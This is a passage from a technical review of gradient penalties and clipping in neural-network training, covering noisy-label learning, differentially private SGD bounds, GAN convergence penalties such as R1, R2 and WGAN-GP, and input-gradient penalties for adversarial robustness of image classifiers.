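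Wang and Mao tested the rule on MNIST after replacing 20 per cent of the training and test labels with random ones. Without clipping, test accuracy fell as the network memorised the wrong labels, but with clipping it stayed near 80 per cent. A perfect classifier would score only 82 per cent on these test labels, since a random label is right one time in ten. A score of 80 per cent corresponds to about 97.5 per cent on the true labels.

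The gap narrowed because the network stopped memorising, while test accuracy stayed close to its best value. Early stopping might have worked as well. The experiment compared clipping with unclipped training, so it cannot separate the effect of lower gradient dispersion from the effect of much smaller steps. With the original labels, clipping brought no significant improvement.

*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) changes the clipping threshold during training because the distribution of gradients shifts as the network learns. Earlier clipping methods for noisy labels used a validation set to choose a fixed threshold.

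### Penalising each example's gradient

Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, add the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|^2=\frac\lambda2\big(\|\bar g\|^2+V\big).$$

This penalty is the same as the implicit penalty in SGD with single-example batches, except for its coefficient. It includes the gradient variance, which a penalty on the full-batch gradient norm leaves out.

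Their data model shows why this can matter. Each input has two patches. One contains $y\mu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector. The other contains Gaussian noise $\xi_i$, drawn afresh for each example. A network can fit the training data by learning $\mu$ or by recognising the individual noise vectors, but only learning $\mu$ works on new data.

The signal produces a gradient component that many examples share, while the noise produces one that is private to each example. Suppose the shared part has length $a$, and the private parts have length $r$ and lie at right angles to it and to one another. Then

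$$\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|^2=a^2+r^2,\qquad \|\bar g\|^2=a^2+\frac{r^2}{n}.$$

With 20 examples, a full-batch penalty registers only a twentieth of the private part. The per-example penalty registers all of it.

Early in training, a two-layer convolutional network learns the signal at a rate proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$ and the noise at a rate proportional to $\|\xi_i\|^2/n$. In one of Meng and colleagues' simulations, the signal has length 1, the noise vectors have length about 20, and there are $n = 20$ examples, so the network learns the noise roughly 20 times as fast as the signal. The penalty's slowing effect, relative to each growth rate, is proportional to the squared length of the patch, so it is about 400 times as strong for the noise as for the signal.

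Meng and colleagues prove that a network trained first with the penalty and then without it reaches an arbitrarily small training loss, and that its test error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. Without the penalty, the training loss becomes just as small, but the theorem guarantees only that the test error stays above 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent, which the paper calls large. The theorems assume a very high-dimensional input, small initial weights and noise much stronger than the signal. In both cases the full-batch gradient ends close to zero, so its final norm does not show whether the network learned the signal or the noise.

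In the simulations, test accuracy was close to 100 per cent at every noise level with the per-example penalty, but only at the lowest level with plain training or the full-batch penalty. All three methods fitted the training data, so the higher test accuracy and the smaller generalisation gap are the same result here.

The per-example penalty also beat plain training on MNIST when Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images and left the test images clean. Because the training and test images came from different distributions, that experiment does not measure the generalisation gap that the theorems bound. It also did not include a full-batch penalty for comparison, so the evidence that variance is what matters comes from the artificial data.

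### The Fisher penalty and its timing

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, penalise gradients computed with labels that the model itself supplies. For each input $x$, they draw a label $\hat y$ from the model's predicted probabilities. The average squared length of the resulting gradients is the trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$, an approximation to the curvature of the loss:

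$$\operatorname{Tr}F=\mathbb{E}_{x,\hat y}\big\|\nabla_w\ell\big(w,(x,\hat y)\big)\big\|^2.$$

For any fixed input, these gradients average to zero over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, because the predicted probabilities sum to one. The trace is therefore their variance. In practice, Jastrzębski and colleagues penalise the squared norm of a batch's average gradient, using one sampled label per input, and recompute the penalty's gradient every ten steps. They justify using this norm by its strong correlation with the trace during training. The zero average gives another justification, since the cross terms cancel in expectation and the expected penalty is the trace divided by the batch size.

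The variance in the generalisation bounds uses the actual labels, while the Fisher penalty uses labels drawn from the model, and the two can differ greatly. If a two-class model gives 99 per cent probability to the wrong label, the squared gradient with respect to its output is 0.98 with the actual label but averages only 0.0099 with labels drawn from the model. The Fisher penalty therefore acts mainly on examples the model is unsure about, which include most examples early in training.

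In their first test, Jastrzębski and colleagues used step sizes 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, which made the networks overfit. The table gives test accuracy for three of the five settings.

| Network and data | Small step size (%) | With batch-gradient penalty (%) | With Fisher penalty (%) | Best step size, no penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 52.57 | 56.44 | 56.73 | 54.67 |
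| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 36.86 | 47.35 | 49.87 | 45.86 |
| Simple convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 71.32 | 75.73 | 79.66 | 76.94 |

The unpenalised networks trained with small steps fitted almost all their training data, so VGG-11 had a gap of about 63 points between training and test accuracy. With the Fisher penalty the gap was at most about 50 points, so the penalty narrowed the gap as well as improving test accuracy. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ordinary batch-gradient penalty did slightly better than the Fisher penalty, with test accuracy of 57.68 per cent against 57.05 per cent. When Jastrzębski and colleagues used the best step size and data augmentation, the Fisher penalty raised test accuracy by between 0.4 and 5.3 points in four settings and lowered it by 0.2 points in the fifth.

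Jastrzębski and colleagues varied when the penalty began, doubling the delay from 1 epoch up to 128. Late starts gave clearly worse final accuracy, although a short delay seemed to help. The trajectory terms in the bounds for SGD weight all steps equally when the step size is constant, so they do not explain this pattern unless an early penalty also lowers the variance later in training.

Another experiment suggests that early training has lasting effects. Two residual networks were trained for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation and one with weak. Eight runs then continued from each network, all with weak regularisation. The runs that started from the network with the lower Fisher trace ended in flatter minima. But the eight runs in each group shared their first 20 epochs, so the experiment compares only two instances of early training.

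The results with noisy labels are the strongest. Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 25 or 50 per cent of the CIFAR-100 training labels at random and compared the penalty with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They also tried a gradient penalty with labels drawn uniformly at random.

| Network and share of labels replaced | Plain training (%) | Mixup (%) | Fisher penalty (%) | Random-label penalty (%) |
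|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 25% | 41.74 | 52.31 | 60.18 | 58.46 |
| ResNet-52, 25% | 53.30 | 61.61 | 58.31 | 57.60 |
| VGG-11, 50% | 30.05 | 39.15 | 51.33 | 50.33 |
| ResNet-52, 50% | 43.35 | 51.71 | 47.99 | 50.08 |

These are test accuracies at each run's best validation epoch, so plain training already benefits from early stopping. The Fisher penalty therefore raised the best-epoch accuracy itself, by up to 21 points, whereas Wang and Mao's clipping rule kept a network near its best accuracy.

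Jastrzębski and colleagues also tracked the relabelled examples separately. At the same training accuracy on clean examples, the penalised network had learned fewer of the wrong labels. They attribute this to the penalty shrinking the gradients that wrong labels produce, because an untrained model's own labels look much like random ones. The random-label penalty gave similar results, which supports this explanation. The Fisher penalty also slowed learning on clean examples, which could cause underfitting when the step size is very small.

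### Differentially private SGD

Developers who train on sensitive records often use differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), which clips gradients and adds noise during training. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any one training example changes the probability of each possible outcome by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance. Khatri (2017), in *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, explored DP-SGD as a remedy for overfitting, because a model can overfit by learning too much from individual records.

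DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a length of at most $C$, adds up the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac\eta b\Big(\sum_{i\in B}\operatorname{clip}_C(g_i)+\nu C\,\xi_t\Big).$$

The number $\nu$ is the noise multiplier. In the notation of the SGLD bounds, the injected noise has standard deviation $\sigma=\eta\nu C/b$, and clipping guarantees the gradient limit $L=C$. The bound of Pensia and colleagues then becomes

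$$RL\frac\eta\sigma\sqrt{\frac Tn}=\frac{Rb}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac Tn}.$$

The clipping norm $C$ and the step size both cancel out. A smaller $C$ shortens the gradients but reduces the noise by the same factor.

The variance bound of Negrea and colleagues retains a trace of $C$. For a loss between 0 and 1, it becomes

$$\frac1{2\nu}\sqrt{\frac bn\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{V_t}{C^2}},$$

where $V_t$ is now the variance of the clipped gradients and cannot exceed $C^2$. Since $bT/n$ is the number of passes through the data, the bound is at most $\sqrt{\text{passes}}/(2\nu)$. Ten passes give 0.16 with a noise multiplier of 10, but a vacuous 1.6 with a multiplier of 1.

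If every gradient is longer than $C$, halving $C$ halves all the clipped gradients and leaves the ratio $V_t/C^2$ unchanged. If $C$ stays fixed, a penalty that makes the gradients shorter than $C$ and more alike lowers the ratio, but the noise also becomes larger relative to the gradients, which makes learning harder.

Wang, Gao and Calmon apply their channel bound to a version of DP-SGD whose noise does not scale with the clipping norm $C$. In this version, $C$ does not cancel out of the bound, because it affects how quickly later noise erases earlier information.

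*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) proves bounds that hold with high probability for a single run. The bounds use max-information, a stricter measure than mutual information of how much a model reveals about its training set. When training uses each example once, the information bound depends on the batch size, the number of steps and the noise multiplier, but again not on the clipping norm. The table shows results for networks trained with several passes over the data, which are covered by the paper's more general theorem.

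| Parameters and data | Training error (%) | Upper bound on test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million, MNIST | 16.4 | 24.8 |
| 10,000, CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| 5.9 million, CIFAR-10 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| 13.2 million, CIFAR-10 | 78.2 | 84.8 |

These bounds limit the gap to between 5 and 8 points, so none of them is vacuous. But random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives an error of 90 per cent, so the two larger networks had learned little even about their training images.

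Lampert and colleagues took the private network as a starting point and trained it further without privacy, minimising a generalisation bound directly. For the largest network, the training error fell to 64.8 per cent and the bound on test error fell by 9 points to 75.7 per cent. The gap between the two grew from 6.6 to 10.9 points even though the bound improved, so the gap can be a misleading measure of how well a network is guaranteed to perform on new data.

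*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on test loss with separate terms for the generalisation gap and the injected noise. The noise term grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so longer training can make a private model worse even if it does not overfit.

Clipping gradients and adding noise interferes most with learning rare patterns. If $k$ examples in a batch share a pattern, their combined gradient along it has length at most $kC$, while the noise in that direction has standard deviation $\nu C$. With a noise multiplier of $\nu = 10$, a pattern in 100 examples can stand out in a single step, but a pattern in one example cannot. The noise that hides whether a person's record was in the data therefore also hides what is unusual about that record. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) proves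 that, under sufficiently strong noise, making the training data more varied no longer lowers its upper bound on test error. It also cites earlier experiments in which private training reduced accuracy most for minority groups.

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) constructs a two-class task on which private gradient descent provably reaches higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent. Because the task was chosen to show that such cases exist, it gives little evidence of how common they are.

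### Averaging the loss over noisy parameters

Clipping and variance penalties act on the trajectory term in the bounds for plain SGD. To lower the flatness term, Wang and Mao turned their proposed penalty on random perturbations into a training method, Gaussian model perturbation, which minimises

$$F_S(w)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[F_S(w+\Delta)-F_S(w)\big],\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2I_d).$$

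To second order, the added term is $\frac{\rho s^2}{2}$ times the trace of the Hessian. The noise is applied only when computing the loss, so it does not accumulate in the parameters as SGLD's noise does.

Wang and Mao set $\rho=0.5$ and $s=0.03$, and estimated the average from three or ten noisy copies of the network at each step. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Like SAM, adversarial model perturbation searches for a nearby point where the loss is high, whereas the Gaussian method samples nearby points at random.

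| Method | VGG16 (%) | PreActResNet18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.16 | 75.69 |
| Mixup | 73.19 | 78.22 |
| Adversarial model perturbation | 74.40 | 78.49 |
| Gaussian perturbation, 3 copies | 74.45 | 78.05 |
| Gaussian perturbation, 10 copies | 75.09 | 78.07 |

The gain of nearly three points for VGG16 is about ten times the standard deviation across the ten runs. However, Wang and Mao took the results for plain training and the other methods from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may account for part of this gain. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN's house numbers, the gains over plain training were below one point. Ten copies did worse than three on SVHN, and even three copies made training take 1.76 times as long.

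These are all test accuracies. If VGG16 fitted its training images perfectly with both methods, the gap between its training and test accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.8 to 24.9 points, about a tenth. If the perturbation also lowered training accuracy, the gap shrank by more, but that extra reduction did not improve accuracy on new images. Dauphin and colleagues found little benefit from random perturbations in their experiments, so the gain on CIFAR-100 may not carry over to other networks and datasets.

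## Experiments with input-gradient penalties in GANs and robust classifiers

Penalties in GANs and robust classifiers usually act on gradients with respect to inputs. The bounds concern parameter updates, so they do not directly cover these penalties. But input and parameter gradients in a neural network share a common factor, which partly links the penalties to the bounds.

### The link through the first layer

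Most networks begin by multiplying the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. Let $h=W_1x$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$, which backpropagation computes on its way from the output to the input. A small change $dx$ in the input changes the loss by $\delta^\top W_1\,dx$, and a small change $dW_1$ in the weights changes it by $\delta^\top dW_1\,x$. The gradients are therefore

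$$\nabla_x\ell=W_1^\top\delta,\qquad \nabla_{W_1}\ell=\delta x^\top.$$

The weight gradient has length exactly $\|\delta\|\|x\|$. The input gradient has length at most $\|W_1\|\|\delta\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Eliminating $\|\delta\|$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}\ell\|.$$

Small weight gradients thus force the input gradient to be small, unless the weights are large or the input is close to zero. The bounds would justify an input-gradient penalty only if a small input gradient also forced the weight gradients to be small, which it does not. Suppose two hidden units both have weights $(3,4)$, the input is $(6,8)$, and the backpropagated signals are 0.2 and −0.2. The signals' contributions to the input gradient cancel, so it is zero, but the weight gradient has length 2.8. Such cancellation is always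 possible when the first layer has more units than inputs. Even where it is impossible, a small input gradient limits only the first layer's weight gradient, and most parameters usually belong to later layers.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, apply the inequality to the network's output $f$ instead of its loss. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared loss, the trace $\tau$ of the Hessian equals the mean squared parameter gradient of the output. Hence

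$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\tau.$$

The same trace appears in the flatness term of Wang and Mao's bound, so a flat minimum has small input gradients if $\|W_1\|$ is moderate.

The factor $\|W_1\|$ matters because multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the outputs and input gradients unchanged but shrinks the first-layer weight gradients to a tenth. Ma and Ying argue that SGD rarely produces such unbalanced networks. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, $\|W_1\|$ rose only from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps.

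They also prove that SGD is stable at such a minimum only if the squared derivative of the output with respect to each parameter averages at most $2/\eta$. Larger steps therefore tighten the limit on input gradients. But for a million parameters and a step size of 0.1, the per-parameter limits add up to a limit of 20 million on the trace, so the theorem is better at predicting that larger steps reduce input gradients than at predicting how large those gradients will be. In their experiments with a fully connected network and VGG-11, the output's gradients with respect to the parameters and the input were strongly correlated, and both were smaller after training with larger steps or smaller batches.

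Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, extend the inequality to all layers:

$$\|\nabla_xf\|^2\le\frac{\|\nabla_wf\|^2}{T_1^2+\dots+T_l^2}.$$

The factor $T_i$ is larger when layer $i$ receives large activations, and smaller when its weights are large or its activations are very sensitive to the input. Training that shrinks the parameter gradients also shrinks the input gradients, unless the sum in the denominator falls just as fast.

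When Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, every network reached zero training loss. Larger steps and smaller batches gave smaller input gradients and higher test accuracy. Adding an explicit input-gradient penalty also raised test accuracy, which is better evidence that the gradients matter, because changing the step size alters much else too. Across networks of different widths, however, test loss was lowest when the input gradients were of intermediate size.

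Ma and Ying offer an explanation for the benefit that does not rely on information theory. Suppose a new image lies within a distance $r$ of a training image that the network fits exactly. If the network's output changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance and the true answer by at most $s^*$, the error on the new image is at most $(s+s^*)r$. A penalty that lowers $s$ between the two images lowers this bound. However, when data vary in many directions, $r$ shrinks slowly as training examples are added. In ten dimensions, halving the spacing of evenly spread examples takes about 1,000 times as many examples, so the argument is useful only if the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

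### Double backpropagation on small datasets

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced an input-gradient penalty for supervised training in the early 1990s. Their method, double backpropagation, minimises

$$\ell(w,z)+\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell(w,z)\|^2.$$

Drucker and LeCun tested it only on networks with two hidden layers.

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, tried it on modern networks with few training data. They used 200 images per class, no data augmentation, and ten runs with different random training sets. They also tested a penalty on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Let $J$ be the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the input, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Then

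$$\nabla_x\ell=J^\top(p-y).$$

As the network becomes confident and correct, $p-y$ and the double-backpropagation penalty both go to zero, even if the logits are still highly sensitive to the input. In a two-class problem, raising the correct class's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks the penalty by a factor of 2,500 if $J$ stays the same. The logit penalty replaces $p-y$ with a random vector $r$ of independent standard Gaussian entries. Since $\mathbb{E}\|J^\top r\|^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $J$, this penalty does not shrink with $p-y$.

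The table gives mean test accuracy. The confidence penalty, included for comparison, discourages overconfident predictions without using input gradients.

| Training data | No added penalty (%) | Double backpropagation (%) | Logit penalty (%) | Confidence penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 97.39 | 97.89 | 97.79 | 97.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 55.63 | 57.45 | 59.24 | 58.30 |
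| CIFAR-100, 20,000 images | 49.56 | 48.72 | 52.49 | 51.04 |

The logit penalty improved accuracy on all three datasets, while double backpropagation lowered it on CIFAR-100. Weight decay had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 48.27 to 55.63 per cent without any gradient penalty. On MNIST, the gradient penalties helped less as the training set grew, but Varga and colleagues still found a benefit with 20,000 images.

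A network could satisfy these penalties without being smooth if its output were flat very close to each training image and changed abruptly between images. Varga and colleagues found that SGD rarely reached such solutions in their experiments, so their penalties also controlled gradients away from the training points.

### Why GAN training goes round in circles

In a GAN, the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a synthetic sample, and the discriminator $D$ assigns each sample a score. With the convention that synthetic samples should score high, the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises

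$$\mathbb{E}_z[f(D(G(z)))]+\mathbb{E}_x[f(-D(x))],\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The generator learns only through the discriminator's input gradient, which shows how to change a synthetic sample to lower its score. Penalising this gradient therefore changes the generator's training signal.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study the effect in a GAN with two parameters. All real data are at 0, the generator puts all its samples at $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is $D(x)=\psi x$. In the limit of small steps, training follows

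$$\dot\theta=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$ and adding them gives zero, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes and the parameters circle the solution $\theta=\psi=0$. When the generator reaches the real data, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator past them. With finite steps, the parameters also move away from the solution. If both networks update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their distance from it doubles in about 550 steps.

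A penalty $\frac\gamma2\|\nabla_xD\|^2$ subtracts $\gamma\psi$ from $\dot\psi$. Near the solution, the eigenvalues of the motion become

$$-\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2},\qquad f'(0)=\frac12.$$

For any positive $\gamma$, both eigenvalues have a negative real part, so the parameters converge. At $\gamma=0.2$ they spiral inwards, and their distance from the solution shrinks by a factor of $e$ every ten units of time. At $\gamma=1$ they no longer spiral, and the distance falls roughly as $e^{-t/2}$. At $\gamma=10$ the slower component takes 40 units of time to shrink by a factor of $e$, because the discriminator's slope is too small to move the generator quickly.

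Mescheder and colleagues prove a similar result for general GANs with either of two penalties, called $R_1$ on real data and $R_2$ on generated data:

$$R_1=\frac\gamma2\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac\gamma2\mathbb{E}_z\|\nabla D(G(z))\|^2.$$

The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, that training starts near a solution and that steps are small. In the experiments, unpenalised training on images quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output (mode collapse). Training with $R_1$ produced stable models of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and of faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels.

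### A penalty that pulls gradients towards one

The best-known GAN penalty does not favour the smallest possible gradients. It comes from the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose generator minimises the average distance one would have to move probability to turn the synthetic distribution into the real one. One can write this distance as the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]-\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)]$$

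over all functions $D$ whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The original WGAN enforced the limit by clipping the discriminator's weights. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping produced overly simple discriminators and made gradients explode or vanish in deep ones. They replaced it with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],\qquad\lambda=10,$$

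where $\hat x$ is a random point on a straight line between a real and a synthetic sample. The target is 1 because the best discriminator has gradients of that length almost everywhere on the two distributions. The penalty lengthens a gradient of 0.5 as readily as it shortens one of 1.5, so its success is not evidence that smaller gradients are better.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures. They measured quality with the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier assigns each picture to one class with high probability and the pictures cover many classes. With the penalised WGAN, 189 architectures scored above 5, compared with 42 for a standard GAN. The two methods had different losses and normalisation layers, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Their best model trained on CIFAR-10 without labels scored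 7.86, slightly above the previous best of 7.72.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* reports that the two-sided penalty did slightly better in early tests than a one-sided penalty, which only reduces gradient norms above 1. But *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found the one-sided version more stable and less sensitive to $\lambda$. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) argues that the penalty acts only at sampled points and leaves much of the input space unconstrained.

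In the two-parameter GAN, Mescheder and colleagues show that the penalised WGAN need not converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps for each generator step. The discriminator's slope has to jump from −1 to 1 when the generator crosses the real data, whereas the zero-centred penalties let the slope be zero there. The limit on the discriminator can also be enforced without a gradient penalty. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) did this with a different objective from optimal transport theory and obtained competitive images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

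*Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective* (Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas, 2019) explains why limiting the discriminator's steepest gradient can strengthen the generator's training signal. Suppose real and synthetic samples lie at 1 and −1, and the discriminator's output is an S-shaped curve centred at 0. If the curve's steepest slope is 1, its slope at the synthetic samples is 0.07. If its steepest slope is 2, the curve is almost flat at those samples, with a slope of only 0.003. Limiting the steepest slope to 1 instead of 2 therefore makes the gradient that the generator uses about 26 times larger.

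### R3GAN and later uses

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a loss that compares each synthetic sample with a real one, $f(D(G(z))-D(x))$. They call the system R3GAN. In a preliminary test on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, they varied the loss and the penalty separately.

| Loss | $R_1$ only | $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
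|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN loss | Training diverged | 693 kinds generated |
| Paired loss | Training diverged | 1,000 kinds generated |

Using both penalties made training stable, and the paired loss added the variety that had been missing. When training with $R_1$ alone failed, the discriminator's gradients exploded on synthetic samples, where $R_1$ does not penalise them. These failures also show how little a local convergence theorem guarantees. Huang and colleagues point out that early training is far from the solution and that a powerful discriminator can memorise the real samples.

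They then measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of a classifier's features on real and synthetic images, so lower is better. They started from a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN that already had $R_1$. On a dataset of faces, the new loss and penalty reduced the FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and changes to the network architecture reduced it further to 7.05. The objective therefore accounts directly for only about 15 per cent of the improvement, though Huang and colleagues argue that its stability made the architectural changes possible. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

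Later papers use the two penalties mainly as a standard recipe. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), which trains models to predict future states in reinforcement learning, includes them in a GAN baseline and lowers their coefficient from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate embryo images from limited data, citing the model's stability and diversity.

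### Stable training and generalisation in GANs

None of the convergence theorems bounds the generalisation gap. In practice, the "real distribution" in the GAN objective is the training set, so a generator that reproduces exactly those images has solved the training problem. A penalty can help training reach this solution without helping the generator produce anything new. Quality scores do not settle whether the generator generalises, since copies of the training images would score almost perfectly if those images were also used as the reference.

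Diversity measures are only a little more informative. R3GAN's recall on CIFAR-10, roughly the share of real images that its output covers, peaked at 0.57, while StyleGAN-XL had a recall of 0.47 despite a slightly better FID. This is evidence that R3GAN did not collapse to a few kinds of image, but a generator that memorised the whole training set would also have high recall.

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) examined how well the discriminator generalises. On real and synthetic samples from two Gaussian distributions, a zero-centred penalty applied only at the samples did not improve generalisation. The WGAN-style penalty helped somewhat, and a zero-centred penalty that also applied between the samples brought the discriminator closest to the theoretical optimum. On MNIST, with five discriminator updates for every generator update, only this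 last penalty produced recognisable digits. GANs with the other penalties had learned nothing after 10,000 iterations. These results suggest that where a penalty applies can matter as much as how small it makes the gradients, and that convergence near a solution does not imply that the discriminator generalises.

### Robust training to first order

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail when someone changes every pixel imperceptibly. Robust training minimises the average worst-case loss,

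$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(w,(x_i+r,y_i)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $r$. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between searching for the perturbation that most increases the loss and updating the parameters on the perturbed examples.

For small perturbations, the loss at $x+r$ is approximately $\ell+r^\top\nabla_x\ell$. The largest value of $r^\top\nabla_x\ell$ under the limit is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, so

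$$\max_{\|r\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+r)\approx\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

This is the same expansion that turned sharpness-aware minimisation into a parameter-gradient penalty, with inputs in place of parameters. If the limit on the perturbation applies to each pixel separately, $p=\infty$ and $q=1$. The worst perturbation then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

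The sum can be large even when no single pixel has much effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input values. If the loss changes at a rate of 0.001 with respect to each, changing every value by $4/255$ can raise the loss by about 2.4 nats. The Euclidean norm of the same gradient is only 0.39, so a small Euclidean norm does not guarantee robustness to this kind of attack.

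### Penalties against multi-step robust training

Adversarial training that searches for each perturbation in several steps takes a lot of compute, and earlier attempts to replace it with a gradient penalty did not match its robustness on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, nearly matched it with a pretrained Swin transformer. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the loss's input derivatives, using only unperturbed images. They weighted the penalty 1.5 times as heavily, relative to the ordinary loss, as in the first-order formula.

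The comparison method used three search steps per update. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and under AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some of which don't use gradients.

| Training | Ordinary images (%) | $\varepsilon=1/255$ (%) | $\varepsilon=2/255$ (%) | $\varepsilon=4/255$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
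| Three-step robust training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At the largest perturbation, the penalty reached 92 per cent of the other method's robust accuracy in 63 per cent of the computing time. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 7 points. Strengthening the penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy by another 1.5 points. The robust models are therefore worse for users whose images are not attacked, even though their input gradients are far smaller.

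The activation function explains much of why earlier attempts failed. With ReLU, a penalised ResNet-50 reached only 6.82 per cent robust accuracy and 16.94 per cent accuracy on ordinary images. Replacing ReLU with the smooth GELU raised these figures to 30.00 and 60.34 per cent. The choice made little difference to three-step robust training, which reached 31.60 per cent robust accuracy with ReLU and 32.64 per cent with GELU. Dauphin and colleagues found a similar dependence in parameter-gradient penalties and traced it to ReLU's missing second derivative. The exact update for input-gradient penalties also needs this derivative.

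Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align its input gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' length. It reached 35.02 per cent robust accuracy, compared with zero for standard training. Alignment may have shortened the gradients indirectly, but the result shows that substantial robustness does not require an explicit length penalty.

### Small gradients that hide weaknesses

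The first-order formula leaves out curvature. If the loss has zero slope at an image but a curvature of 1,000 in some direction, a move of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 5, while the formula predicts no increase. A penalty can thus shrink the gradient at the training images while the loss still rises steeply nearby. An attack that follows the gradient may then miss the weakness, making the classifier look more robust than it is, which researchers call gradient masking.

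In measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on an ordinary ResNet-50, a ten-step gradient attack failed on 0.25 per cent of 10,000 images. On those images, the sum of the absolute input derivatives averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the images where the attack succeeded. Yet AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the images with tiny gradients were vulnerable too. One likely reason their gradients were so small is the factor $p-y$, which makes the loss gradient vanish when a network is very confident.

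The penalised Swin transformer withstood AutoAttack, which has exposed gradient masking in earlier defences. Its accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, as expected for a genuinely robust classifier under a working attack. This is good evidence that masking does not explain the result, although no set of attacks can rule out a stronger one.

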